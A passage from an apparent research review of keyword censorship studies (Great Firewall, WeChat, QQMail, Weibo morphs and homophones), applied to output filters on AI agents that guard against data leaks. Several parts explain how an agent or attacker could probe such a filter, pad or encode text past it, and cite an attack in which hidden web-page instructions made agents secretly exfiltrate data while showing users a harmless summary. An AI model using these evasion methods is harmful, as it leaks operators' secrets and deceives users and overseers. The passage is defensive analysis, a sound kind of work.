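A reset shows that a string triggered the filter on one route at one time, but not why somebody listed the string. Crandall and colleagues, for example, found "conversion rate" on the list and could not say whether it was there on purpose. Tests also don't show whether users give up, try again, switch to other software or avoid the subject from then on. Crandall and colleagues thought the last of these effects mattered most. Tests also can't detect whether the firewall records who sent the word.

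Tests from abroad may not show which words the filter blocks for people in China. According to its FAQ, the ConceptDoppler project assumed that the filter treated traffic the same in both directions and used one list for requests and responses. Later work contradicts the first assumption. Rambert and colleagues found that the firewall blocked "Coronavirus" and "Remdesivir" only in requests entering China. Hoang and colleagues found about 1,000 domains, many belonging to Google or to circumvention tools, that triggered the filter for encrypted web traffic only when the request came from inside China.

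The choice of test words also limits the results, since testers can find only what they think to try. Leaked files offer a rare way to check what they miss. In September 2025, somebody leaked 572 GiB of internal material from Geedge Networks, a company that builds censorship software for China and other governments. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leak and compared them with the two lists that censorship researchers use most.

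### From words to server names and traffic patterns

Most of this research depended on readable web traffic, but websites have since moved to HTTPS, which encrypts the path, the headers and the page. Rambert and colleagues repeated their tests over HTTPS and found no evidence that the firewall decrypted anything. The name of the site usually remained visible, however, because browsers send it unencrypted at the start of a connection in a field called the server name indication (SNI). A server hosting several sites uses this field to respond for the right one.

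The firewall reads the server name (SNI) that a browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection, but apparently checks it against a different list from the one it uses for unencrypted requests. It reset a connection when the SNI was facebook.com, but not when the SNI was a made-up site name containing "ultrasurf", the name of a circumvention tool and a blocked keyword in unencrypted requests. Rambert and colleagues concluded that the SNI list probably contains only the names of whole sites.

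This makes the filter much less precise. In 2014, people in China could read Wikipedia except for many individual pages, because the firewall could see which page they had requested. With only the server name in view, it has to block all of Wikipedia or none of it. (An agent's operator has an advantage here, because the operator can usually check the text before it is encrypted.)

An overly broad rule does more damage when it applies to whole sites. China's national firewall filters domain lookups, which return a site's numerical address. Its pattern for torproject.org, the site of the anonymity software Tor, once also matched mentorproject.org. Hoang and colleagues found that the censors had largely fixed such errors, in many cases by requiring a dot before the name. *A Wall Behind A Wall*, by Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, describes a newer filter in Henan province with broader rules. It checks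 site names in traffic leaving the province, and at various times it blocked every domain under general endings such as .org.uk and .com.au. At one point it blocked ten times as many domains as the national firewall.

The recent large measurements therefore count site names instead of words. Over 20 months in 2022 and 2023, Hoang and colleagues tested 1.02 billion domain names and found that the firewall blocked 943,000 registered domains over HTTP but only 55,000 over HTTPS. They suggest that the HTTP list is longer partly because it is older and partly because inspecting HTTPS takes more resources. In January 2025, however, Zohaib and colleagues tested seven million names from a ranking of popular sites and found about 105,000 blocked over HTTP and 102,000 over HTTPS. The HTTPS list may have grown, or the two lists may differ mainly in obscure sites that the ranking leaves out. Neither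 study repeated the earlier tests of individual words, so neither shows how reliably the firewall still catches a forbidden word in the little text that remains unencrypted.

QUIC hides the server name slightly better because it encrypts even the first packet, but anyone who sees that packet can work out the key from its contents. Since April 2024, the firewall has decrypted these packets and compared the server name with another list. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Zohaib and colleagues found 58,207 names on that list, about a third of which belonged to sites that did not use QUIC.

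Like earlier filters, the new filter failed to reassemble a first message that was split across packets. In September 2024, Google's Chrome browser began sending first messages too large for one packet. Other gaps look deliberate. For example, the filter skips any packet whose source port, a number that identifies the sending program's connection, is not higher than its destination port. Traffic from users to websites usually has the higher source port, so the rule reduces the filter's work while still covering most of these packets. In an hour of traffic at a US university, it would have covered 92% of QUIC's opening packets while requiring closer inspection of only 30% of all packets sent over UDP, the protocol QUIC runs on.

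If the server name is encrypted too, a censor can block connections that use that encryption. Rambert and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that the firewall was blocking every connection that used an early standard for encrypting the SNI. Many people avoid the name filters by sending their traffic through a proxy, a computer abroad that fetches pages for them. Some proxies encrypt everything, so their traffic contains no readable word or site name for a filter to match. According to *CensorLess* (2026), which reviews current blocking methods, China, Iran and Russia now try to recognise such proxies from patterns in the traffic. China is the only country known to have also built a system that contacts suspected proxies to confirm what they are.

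## Measurements of keyword filtering in chat, email and search services

Encrypting web traffic hides a message from the network, but usually not from the company whose chat, email or search service handles it. The company's software can read the plain text and hold each message while checking it. Operators of AI agents can do the same, so these services are a closer comparison than the Great Firewall. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what people write on their platforms and largely leaves them to compile their own keyword lists.

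### Lists in the user's app

TOM-Skype, the version of Skype that TOM Online offered in China until 2013, checked chat messages against word lists stored in the app. Knockel, Crandall and Saia (2011), in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, recovered these lists in full. TOM had encrypted the lists, but the app had to decrypt them to use them, so each user's computer held everything needed to read them. The researchers redirected the app's requests for its latest list to their own server, sent the app altered lists and watched which words it blocked. This was enough to work out the encryption in the older versions. Newer versions used a much stronger cipher, but with a key already known from an earlier version.

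The older versions came with 108 forbidden words, which the app replaced with a downloaded list of 442. The newest version also downloaded 158 entries that it didn't block. If an incoming message contained one, the app only reported the message to TOM. A tester who saw only which messages arrived would never have found these entries, most of which concerned forced demolitions in Beijing. The blocking list also contained phrases that few testers would think to try, such as "McDonald's in front of Chunxi Road in Chengdu", which came from instructions for a protest.

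An operator has the same problem if the agent can read the filter's configuration, for instance because the file is in the agent's working folder. The agent, or an attacker directing it, can then check a text against the rules before sending anything.

### Lists on a server

WeChat, China's dominant chat app, keeps its list of blocked keywords on its servers, so a tester has to send messages and see which ones arrive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this with 26,821 keywords taken from the lists of other Chinese apps. Its *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reports that in one-to-one chats in June 2016, WeChat blocked only two of them, the simplified and traditional spellings of "Falun Gong". Two months later, it blocked neither. It blocked more keywords in group chats, which could have up to 500 members. The filter applied only to accounts registered with a mainland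 Chinese phone number, so a tester who used another kind of account or tested only one-to-one chats would have found almost no blocking.

WeChat used to tell senders when it blocked a message. By June 2016 it was blocking messages without notifying the sender or the recipient. Citizen Lab could still tell which messages were blocked because it controlled both the sending and receiving accounts. Silently blocking an AI agent's output would not fully hide the filter's decisions from a data thief, since the thief sees what gets through. But a thief who receives nothing can't be sure whether the filter blocked the data or the agent never sent it.

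### Why filters combine keywords

To save time, the researchers pasted a few hundred keywords into one message. If WeChat blocked it, they split it in half, tested each half, and kept halving the blocked part. They soon found blocked messages whose keywords all passed when sent one at a time, because WeChat was filtering combinations of keywords. For example, it blocked any group message that contained "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement", in any position, but let each keyword through alone. It even blocked a message in which somebody gives June 4 as their birthday and mentions being a student and reading a book about democracy movements.

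As that example shows, combinations can still block innocent messages, but they block far fewer than single terms do. A rule against "June 4" alone would block every message about a birthday or meeting on that date. Suppose the date appears in one innocent message in 1,000, and one in 100 of those also contains "student". A rule that requires both terms would then block one innocent message in 100,000.

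Requiring several terms together lowers recall. A sender can evade the rule by putting the words in separate messages or replacing any one of them, and people who aren't trying to evade it may leave one out. If people writing about the protests use each of the three terms 80% of the time, independently of the others, a rule for one term catches 80% of their messages, while a rule that requires all three catches only 51% (0.8³). Microsoft's card number rule has the same trade-off if an operator blocks only numbers with a card-related word or expiry date nearby.

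### Finding the words that blocked a message

Keyword combinations make a blocklist harder to reconstruct, because a tester whose news article is blocked doesn't know how many of its words triggered the filter. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, found flaws in the method researchers had been using and developed one that needs, on average, 10.3% as many messages as the old one.

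Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), which used the new method to study search platforms, explains the steps. For the birthday message, the tester cuts off the second half and sends the rest. If the filter still blocks it, the tester cuts more; if it passes, the tester restores part of what was cut. Repeating this finds the shortest opening stretch that the filter still blocks. That stretch ends where "democracy movement" ends. The tester then finds where the term begins and sends it alone. It passes, so the rule must need something else. The tester repeats the search in the text before the term until the words found so far are enough to trigger a block. Each search for the end of a term in a 1,000-character text takes about ten messages, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 possibilities to one.

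According to Lantern, a database that uses AI to extract findings from censorship papers, the 10.3% comes from averages of 342.72 messages per article for the old method and 35.47 for the new one. At those rates, testing the 5,521 articles in the paper's dataset would take about 1.9 million messages with the old method and 196,000 with the new one. Lantern also reports that the old method gave wrong results in 44% of test cases, mainly because it missed terms that appeared more than once. If an article contains "student" twice, deleting either one leaves the message blocked, so testing each deletion separately can make the word seem irrelevant. Articles repeat the names of their subjects, so this error was probably less common when researchers tested lists of distinct keywords.

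The number of messages matters because the companies have made testing harder. According to Lantern, platforms had begun to require real phone numbers for new accounts and to ban accounts that sent too much sensitive content. Even so, the researchers confirmed 1,956 combinations between September 2017 and October 2018. They published their program as *censored keyword isolation*, and it needs only a function that returns whether a given text was blocked. The same program could test an agent's filter if the sender can see the filter's decisions.

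Testers can therefore recover part of a secret list on a server, but only if they start from a text that the filter blocks. For political censorship, they can find such texts in the news or in other companies' lists, but they can't find a random key there. If a filter lists Northwick's live key as an exact string, a tester learns nothing until they send the whole key, and they can't feasibly guess its 119 random bits. A pattern rule reveals more, because a tester can invent keys in Northwick's format, change them a little at a time and learn which disguises the filter misses.

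### An email filter that reveals its decisions

Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, tested QQMail, China's most popular email service, without having an account on it. When one mail server delivers a message to another, the receiving server replies with a code and a short explanation. QQMail's server replied "Mail content denied" if a message contained forbidden material, even if the address did not exist. If a harmless message was sent to the same address, the server replied that the mailbox was unavailable. They could therefore test the filter without delivering anything to anyone.

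They found 173 forbidden combinations in about five weeks, 101 of which consisted of a single term. To check these results, they sent emails between a QQMail account and a Gmail account. QQMail blocked all 40 messages that should have triggered the filter and passed all 40 that should not have. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier point that a filter avoids the Great Firewall's random misses if it holds messages until it has checked them.

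QQMail's filter also decoded base64 before matching, as Knockel and Ruan found by sending all their test messages in that encoding. Base64 is a standard way to transmit email, and the message header identifies it so that the receiving program can decode it. The tests don't show whether the filter would also decode base64 that a sender had pasted into the text.

The filter read only the first 102,400 bytes of each message, so forbidden text placed after that point would pass. This is about 34,000 Chinese characters, more than most people write in an email, but an agent could easily put that much harmless text first. The server also temporarily banned computers that sent too many messages, which the researchers avoided by sending one every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At that rate, they could still have tested nearly 100 million characters a day. A limit on the number of messages therefore does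 little to slow a tester unless the operator also limits message length.

Knockel and Ruan found 43 words or combinations that switched off filtering rules, which they called extenuating combinations. Each forbidden combination had its own set of zero to 38 of these. Many were the addresses of link-shortening services, such as "goo.gl/". Others looked like things a censor would want to block, including the name of a human rights defender and "Falun Gong" in traditional characters. A sender who knew a suitable extenuating combination could get a forbidden email through by adding it.

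The researchers could not explain this. If QQMail's spam filter had acted first and kept the political filter from running, the exceptions should have been the same for every rule, but they differed. The researchers thought it unlikely that the company was letting sensitive messages through to watch dissidents, because they saw no pattern in which exceptions went with which rules. They also spent five days looking for words that would switch a rule back on and found none.

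QQMail's filter also stopped checking messages between a user and an outside address once the user had written to that address. This exception may have been meant to reduce false alarms, but it revealed whom users had written to. Anyone could send a user a forbidden message with a forged sender address, and if the server accepted it, the user had written to that address before. By July 2021, the researchers could no longer reproduce this. An agent's filter could leak similar information if it skips approved recipients and outsiders can see its decisions. Exceptions also let content through unchecked, as with the comment that makes Yelp's scanner skip a line.

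### Eight search platforms

For *Missing Links*, Citizen Lab tested eight search platforms in China, including the search engines Baidu and Microsoft Bing, the microblogging site Weibo, and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). A search can return nothing simply because nothing matches, so the researchers used searches that should always return results. On Bing, for example, they searched for pages that contained either "microsoft" or the term they were testing. If nothing came back, Bing had blocked the search. On the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, they searched for pages that did *not* contain the term. The filter blocked these searches too, because it matched the term even when the search excluded it.

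The researchers drew their test words from thousands of censorship lists found on other platforms, which contained 505,903 keywords. They found 60,774 distinct forbidden combinations across the platforms they tested. Any two companies' lists usually have little overlap, but developers often copy lists or take them to new jobs, so a large enough collection is a good source of guesses. The platforms hindered automated testing. Baidu required somebody to solve a captcha once a day for each browser session. Douyin eventually returned nothing for any search, so the researchers had to give up on testing it with the full collection.

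Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Broad rules also caused more collateral damage. Weibo restricted searches for the Hong Kong musician DoughBoy because the name contains "ghb", an illegal drug, and for "potato" because it contains "pot". A journalist who noticed the "potato" restriction had assumed it was political, because "little potato" is a Chinese nickname for the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau. In a test of 18,863 names of well-known people, Douyin restricted slightly more names for political reasons than Weibo did, apparently without restricting any by accident. Precise rules can therefore work as well as broad ones when the operator can name the targets, as an agent's operator often can.

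Five of the eight platforms also had a milder response, which Citizen Lab calls soft censorship. When a search matched a rule, they returned results only from approved websites or verified accounts, so a match on the denylist triggered an allowlist. Across all platforms, 1,054 of the names triggered a restriction, and 449 of these triggered only soft censorship. Users are less likely to notice a restriction if they still get results. The researchers detected soft censorship by limiting their searches to sources that would not be on the approved list, such as microsoft.com.

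An appendix shows a way to get forbidden searches past Weibo's filter, but these searches often found nothing because Weibo had already used the same rules to delete posts.

The method in these tests assumes that the filter is a list of keywords. It returned four keyword combinations that appeared to make Bing block all results, but Citizen Lab believes these were not real rules. Bing was probably using a machine-learning classifier to detect pornographic searches, and some of the classifier's decisions looked like keyword matches. As of 2023, Citizen Lab had not seen such classifiers used for real-time political censorship. It suggested that a classifier would cause too many false alarms and would be hard to keep current with daily changes in what was sensitive.

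### What companies add to the list

Where posts stay online, companies can have people check what a word list has caught. King, Pan and Roberts studied this in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) by submitting posts to Chinese social media sites and setting up a site of their own. According to Lantern's summary, they found automated review on two-thirds of the sites they surveyed. The filters classified text poorly, and tens of thousands of human censors read the posts the filters held back. A false alarm therefore delayed a post but didn't necessarily suppress it, so the sites could use broader rules than automatic blocking would have allowed.

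*Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) reports that Weibo could refuse a suspicious post openly, hold it for a manual check while blaming a technical delay, or publish it so that only its author could see it. Weibo also deleted posts after publication. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) found in *The Velocity of Censorship* that it usually deleted a post and its reposts at almost the same time. In over 82% of cases, the deletion times had a standard deviation of less than five minutes. A disguised word could get a post past the filter, but a person might recognise it later and remove every copy.

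Companies have also extended their automated checks. In *Sensitive Word Matching Algorithms in Vivo's Content Review System*, the phone maker vivo describes its four-stage system, which begins with an allowlist and matches word combinations and words that sound alike. Citizen Lab found that WeChat has one filter that reads the text in images and another that recognises pictures similar to banned ones. Citizen Lab (2020) also found that WeChat monitored files and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to expand its censorship of Chinese accounts.

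Only some of these additions would help against exfiltration. Deleting a post an hour after publication still limits how many people see it, but once a stolen key has reached the thief, deleting the message doesn't help and the operator would have to replace the key. Human review works if it happens before the message is sent and the reviewer can recognise the disguise. Knockel and Ruan consider such review practical for posts that stay online, but not for web browsing or real-time chat. An agent's operator could review only the messages the filter flags, though even this can be too much work. In the larger Northwick example, reviewers checking what the randomness test flags would have to read about 600 harmless messages to find two leaks, and they would never see the other two.

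## How writers reword to pass filters, and how censors respond

Weibo users have written about "river crabs" to mean censorship, because the Chinese word for river crab sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonise", which was already slang for censoring. A word that readers understand as standing for a censored one is called a morph. A keyword filter misses a morph until somebody adds it to the list, and by then writers may have switched to another. How well a list works therefore depends on how fast the censor learns new wordings and how much innocent text it must block to cover them.

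### How people coin morphs, and why

In *Be Appropriate and Funny*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) sorted 548 randomly selected morphs, mostly replacements for people's names, by how writers had made them. About 13% used characters that sound similar to the original, and fewer than 1% split a character into its parts. A filter could reverse many of these by normalising text before matching, for example by converting it all to its pronunciation. But about half of the morphs drew on the person's looks, career or public image. Barack Obama became "Staring at the sea", after a piece of calligraphy he received in China. Other morphs take several steps to explain. The politician Zhou Yongkang became "Instant Noodles" because his name shares a character with a noodle brand. A conversion table can't recover the original name from morphs like these, so a censor has to learn them one at a time.

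Many people coin morphs for reasons other than avoiding censorship. The researchers classified 6.6% of their sample as meant solely to avoid censorship, 26% as meant to be humorous or vivid, 16% as expressing sarcasm or strong feeling, and 25% as having mixed purposes. Inferring a writer's motive from a word involves some guesswork.

In *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson (2013) looked for a more direct link with censorship. They collected posts and comments from about 280,000 Weibo users over 44 days in spring 2013 and identified 37 widely discussed topics. Eleven of these had new morphs, meaning terms that had hardly appeared before the topic arose. In the two topics that Weibo censored most heavily, between 63% and 97% of posts and comments used morphs, depending on the group of users. These topics were a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping and a local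 official whom people mocked for his expensive watch after an earthquake. Weibo censored 82% of the sampled posts about the official, and users gave him names such as "brother no-watch".

In the taxi case, the driver's name and the morph were equally common at first. Ten hours after Weibo began to censor posts with the name, use of the morph rose sharply and use of the name fell. Only about 9% of users wrote both the original word and a morph, so few people changed their own wording. The shift came from people who joined the discussion later and picked up the morph from others, which means one inventive writer can be enough to get many people past a filter.

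The evidence that censorship caused the rewording is weaker than these figures suggest. The pattern comes mainly from two topics, and in a third, about bird flu, Weibo censored 20% of posts but users coined no morphs. Some of the supposed morphs were ordinary descriptions. People who wrote "Beijing taxi driver" may not have known the man's name. Morphs were also more common in comments than in posts, even though Chen and colleagues saw Weibo remove comments only if they were spam or contained malicious links. They suggest that commenters can use obscure morphs more easily because the post makes the meaning clear.

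### Altered hashtags on Instagram

Writers in alphabetic languages can change the spelling instead. In 2012, Instagram and other platforms announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram made some of these communities' hashtags unsearchable, and users responded with variant spellings. *Thyghgapp* (2016), a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, takes its title from one such spelling of "thigh gap". Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. Their title, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, shows one hashtag altered twice.

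A platform can list each variant as it appears, but there are many possible variants. Replacing any one letter of "anorexia" gives 200 spellings, and replacing any two gives another 17,500. A single rule could instead block any word that differs from a banned term by up to two changed, added or missing letters. That rule would catch both variants in the title, but it would also block "anoxia", the medical term for a lack of oxygen.

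Georgia Tech's announcement of the Chancellor study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), also claimed in its headline that bans make the problem worse. The evidence was that posts with altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the larger community. This comparison does not show that the ban caused the difference, because people who took the trouble to learn the altered tags may already have been more unwell or more committed to the community. Stewart and colleagues also describe altered spelling as a way for a community to build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so the habit could continue after the platform lifted its ban.

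Chancellor's team suggested keeping the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected one links to organisations that offer help. Users would then have less reason to disguise their tags, and the platform could still see who was searching for the tags.

### Substitutes drawn at random

Censors can easily add a popular morph to a keyword list because everybody uses the same one. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tried to remove this weakness in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*. Their software replaces a censored word with a homophone, a word that sounds the same, and can choose a different one each time.

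Chinese has many homophones. A sample of 11.7 million public Weibo posts contained 12,166 distinct characters but only 419 distinct sounds, ignoring tone. That is about 29 characters per sound, so a two-character word has roughly 840 (29²) spellings that sound alike.

For each character of the censored word, the software looks up all characters with the same sound and scores them by how common they are. It adds up the scores for every combination, keeps the 20 highest and picks one of them at random. The software favours common characters because readers recognise them and because they also turn up in ordinary posts, so a censor who bans the substitute may block innocent text. Long strings seldom occur by chance, so a censor can ban them without blocking much innocent text. For censored words of four or five characters, the software therefore uses a substitute of only two or three.

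Choosing substitutes at random gives little protection by itself. A censor who knows the method can generate the same 20 substitutes for every word. For the 422 censored keywords in the study, this produced only 8,400 entries, which software can check easily. The defence therefore depends on how many innocent posts those entries would also block.

To test the method, the researchers took posts from Freeweibo, a website that republishes what Weibo has censored. They did not know which words had led to the censorship, so they drew 608 keyword combinations from the site's most popular search terms and words that were unusually frequent in censored posts, and took the latest censored post for each combination. They submitted every post to Weibo from 12 new accounts in two versions, one with the original wording and one with substitutes. For 48 hours after each post went up, they checked every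 minute whether other users could still see it.

| | Original wording | With substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| Lost with a closed or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Mean life of the individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

### What the experiment found

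The paper's headline result is that, among posts Weibo removed individually (31 originals and 177 altered posts), the altered ones stayed up three times as long. This comparison can mislead because it leaves out the share of posts that were removed. Suppose one group of 100 posts loses two after an hour each, and another group of 100 loses fifty after four hours each. The removed posts in the second group lasted four times as long, but only 50 of that group's posts would still be up the next day, compared with 98 in the first.

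In the experiment, Weibo individually removed about 31% of the published altered posts and only 6% of the published originals. The researchers note that more altered posts were published, but the difference was only 24 posts, too few to explain 146 more removals. Closed accounts may explain part of the gap, because Weibo doesn't need to remove posts one by one once it has closed the account. By subtraction, 195 originals and 62 altered posts disappeared because Weibo had blocked or frozen the account. If some accounts closed early, the remaining individual removals would also tend to be quick ones, which would make the originals look shorter-lived than they were.

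After 48 hours, 41% of the published originals and 41% of the published altered posts were gone, with no statistically significant difference. The substitutes may have delayed censorship for some posts, but they did not reduce it overall. A delay still helps a political post, because people can read and share it in the meantime.

The difference in publication is small and somewhat uncertain. The paper's table lists 576 published altered posts, but according to its text, 46 of the 608 were not published, which would leave 562. The other counts in the paper fit 576. The difference from 552 is statistically significant if the correct number is 576, but would be well within chance if it is 562 (p ≈ 0.3).

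The test also left little room to show how much disguising the words helps, because Weibo published 91% of the 608 posts in their original wording, though it had censored all of them before. It openly refused only 7 originals and 10 altered posts at the moment of posting. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues offer two explanations. Their new accounts had no followers, while the original posters were popular, and many of the posts discussed events that had ended long ago. The second explanation fits their finding that Weibo removed a larger share of the more recent posts in both versions. The result might differ for a popular writer during a current scandal, when censors pay more attention but the words are also more likely to be on an active list.

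### Whether readers could follow

Rewording a post to pass a filter is useful only if the intended readers can still understand it. The researchers recruited 22 Chinese speakers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had three of them read each altered post. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers reported no difficulty understanding the content. Two of the other three posts were nearly two years old, and the software had replaced all the important keywords of the story.

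Readers guessed all the censored keywords in only 30% of readings and at least half of them in 60%, although the instructions told them that some words had been replaced with homophones. The scoring was lenient and accepted a guess that contained the keyword or formed part of it. Readers could probably follow many posts from the surrounding text without working out the disguised word. That is good enough for political commentary, but a reader who needs an exact name or number would often fail to recover it.

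Readers can also fail to understand morphs that people coin themselves. Zhang and colleagues asked nine Chinese speakers to identify the people behind 187 human-made morphs and 382 generated by the researchers' software. Readers scored 76% on the human-made morphs and 67% on the machine-made ones, with half credit for an unsure answer. Some had trouble because a morph was new to them, and others because they did not know the person it referred to. The machine-made morphs were also harder to remember. They made up two-thirds of the test but only a fifth of the morphs that readers correctly recalled afterwards.

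### What it would cost to ban the substitutes

To estimate the collateral damage of blocking the substitutes, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues searched for them in a sample of 11.7 million public posts and found an average of 5,510 matching posts per keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so blocking the substitutes would affect about 47,000 innocent posts per keyword per day. For 422 keywords, the total is nearly 20 million a day, or about 20% of all posts.

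The 47,000 figure is the average number of posts that banning one substitute would block, though the researchers present it as the effect of banning every substitute. Their procedure counts the posts that match any of a keyword's substitutes, then divides by the number of substitutes. Banning all 20 could block up to 940,000 posts per keyword per day.

The 20% total could also be too high, because it counts a post twice if the post matches substitutes for two keywords. Adding up the matches for all 20 substitutes for every keyword in the same way gives almost 400 million posts a day, four times as many as Weibo carried, so many posts must match several substitutes. Without knowing how much the matches overlap, nobody can tell whether a complete ban would block more or less than 20% of Weibo.

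An average also hides differences between substitutes. The software picks characters that are common individually, but two common characters can form a combination that hardly anyone writes. The researchers acknowledge that many of their substitutes have no meaning. A censor could ban only the rare combinations and block few ordinary posts. If 15 of a word's 20 substitutes were rare, this would catch three-quarters of the disguised posts until the writers changed their software.

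The alternative to a ban is to have people read the posts that match. At 50 posts a minute, a speed the researchers took from earlier work, one person would need more than 15 hours to read 47,000 posts. For 422 keywords, this comes to about 6,600 hours a day, or about 830 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the matches for all 20 substitutes would take longer, but no more than the roughly 4,200 shifts a day needed to read every post on Weibo at that speed. Reading every post would be very expensive, though not obviously impossible for an industry that already employed many human censors.

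### How quickly censors catch up

*The Velocity of Censorship* measured how quickly Weibo censored posts by checking the pages of about 3,500 users once a minute in the summer of 2012. It counted a deletion as censorship only if Weibo returned an error message that did not seem to appear when users deleted their own posts. About 5% of these deletions happened within 8 minutes of posting, almost 30% within half an hour and about 90% within a day. Deletions were most common between 5 and 10 minutes after posting.

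These users were atypical because the researchers had chosen people whose posts Weibo often deleted. Chen and colleagues ran similar checks for a week in 2013 and compared different kinds of users. Weibo deleted about half of the censored posts by celebrities within an hour, but fewer than a fifth of those by people the researchers had selected from the comment sections. Weibo may watch prominent writers more closely, or those writers may write more objectionable posts. Either way, posts from the new accounts in the homophone experiment may have stayed up longer than a well-known critic's would.

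Some deletions followed the discovery of a new morph. In the 2012 study, writers mocked China as the "Celestial Empire" but replaced the first character with a look-alike that seems to consist of the characters for "bastard". For weeks, the researchers saw only a handful of posts with this term deleted each day. Then, on 22 August, 14 disappeared within minutes, some of them several weeks old. The researchers thought a censor had probably noticed the term and ordered its removal everywhere.

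Other disguises in the same data were simpler. Writers put a hyphen or slash between the two characters of the city name Qidong, and replaced the middle character of President Hu Jintao's name with a pair of brackets. Normalisation could catch the divided city name, but the president's name would need its own rule because one character is missing.

Censors also take words off the list. Weibo blocked searches for "Communist Party" written backwards in April 2011 but had stopped by that October. Researchers used the phrase, which was no longer blocked, to find the first users for their study, because people who had written it were likely to discuss sensitive topics.

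### Software that decodes morphs

A censor could also use software to work out what an unfamiliar word stands for. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this in *Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data*. Given a morph, or coded name, such as "Peace West King", their software collects texts from the same period in other sources, where writers may use real names. It then compares the morph with the people named in those texts and chooses the most similar one, in this case the politician Bo Xilai. The method needs uncensored text about the same events, and somebody must first identify the word as a morph.

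Finding morphs is a separate problem from working out whom they refer to. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated censor that first picked out likely morphs and then tried to identify the person behind each one. They tested it on 151 human-made and 247 machine-made morphs that most readers had understood. The censor missed more of the machine-made morphs because it was trained on human-made examples. Once it had found a morph, though, it identified the person more easily if the morph was machine-made, because human-made morphs were more indirect. A writer who wants to avoid such a censor therefore needs a morph that neither stands out in the text nor follows a predictable method.

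A later system by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015) performs both steps without a starting list of morphs or possible targets. Such a system could reduce the human work of keeping a list current. It would still make errors, so a censor that used it to block posts automatically would block some posts by innocent writers.

These systems predate current language models, which have learned from far more text and can use a whole conversation as context. A current model would probably recognise many of the morphs that defeated the older software, especially those that people have explained online. It could also coin new ones for a writer in seconds. Even with better decoding, a censor may not be able to block messages in time. In the 2014 study, Zhang and colleagues describe morphs as protection against a censor who must decide almost immediately whether to block a message. If a morph takes a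 day to decode and most readers see the message in the first hour, the censor is too late to keep it from them.

### Who pays for each round

The studies describe different parts of one cycle. A censor blocks a word, writers replace it, and the censor extends the blocklist until new entries block too much innocent text. The censor then has to add human or statistical review. Each step burdens someone, often someone other than the writer or censor who took it.

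| Step | Who bears the cost | Form of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block a word | Innocent writers | Lost posts that use the word in another sense |
| Reword | Writers and readers | Effort to coin or learn a morph, and readers who miss the meaning |
| Extend the list | Censor | Constant search for new morphs |
| Add broad or common terms | Innocent writers, then the platform | More blocked posts, and users who may leave |
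| Review by people | Censor and delayed writers | Wages, and waiting time if review comes before publication |
| Review by software | Censor and innocent writers | Development work and wrong guesses |

Writers have an advantage at first, because one person can coin a morph in a moment and everyone else can copy it, while the censor has to notice it among millions of posts. If the morph is a rare word, the censor can then add it to the list with little effort. Morphs made of common words are harder to ban. A censor can block "brother no-watch" without affecting anyone else, but blocking "Beijing taxi driver" would also remove ordinary posts that mention one. Banning more phrases like this would damage the service that the censor wants to keep running.

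A public morph has to be clear enough for strangers to understand, so a censor can learn it too. More obscure wording lasts longer but reaches fewer people. Two people who have agreed on a private code do not face this trade-off, since only one reader has to understand the message and nobody needs to explain the code in public. The studies of morphs and hashtags therefore provide little evidence about how long a private code would last, and they probably underestimate it.

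The cycle may also end because the topic goes out of date. The topics that Chen and colleagues studied lasted 4.6 days on average. If a censor needs a week to discover a morph for one, the new entry will catch very little. The cycle can repeat many more times for permanently sensitive topics such as Tiananmen.

Finally, a censor can act against the writer instead of the words. This requires no new list entries, and a writer whose disguise fails may lose old posts along with the new one. In the homophone experiment, 195 of the 226 originals that disappeared after publication did so because the accounts that posted them were closed or frozen. The researchers gave phone numbers to verify the frozen accounts, but Weibo replied each time that the system was busy. By the end, they could still use six of their 12 accounts.

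## What the censorship findings predict for AI agents

The research on censorship supports six predictions about filters on agents, each of which depends on a condition.

1. A filter misses data that leave through a channel it does not read or in an encoding it does not undo, if the agent can reach such a channel or produce such an encoding.
2. A filter catches nearly all listed text that arrives unaltered, if it reads the channel and holds each message until it has finished checking.
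3. Adding entries to cover rewordings raises the false positive rate, if the new entries also occur in innocent text.
4. A list of sensitive topics goes out of date, if the topics change faster than somebody updates the list.
5. A sender can reconstruct part of the list, or find disguises that pass, if they can see which messages the filter blocks and can make enough attempts.
6. Operators add other controls, if the leaks that the list misses cost them more than the controls do.

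### Which conditions agents meet

An agent with web access meets the first condition if its operator filters only the replies. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent leaked the data only through web requests and showed the user a harmless summary. The researchers had written the hidden instructions to trigger a web request, so this figure mostly reflects their choice of channel, but real attackers can make the same choice.

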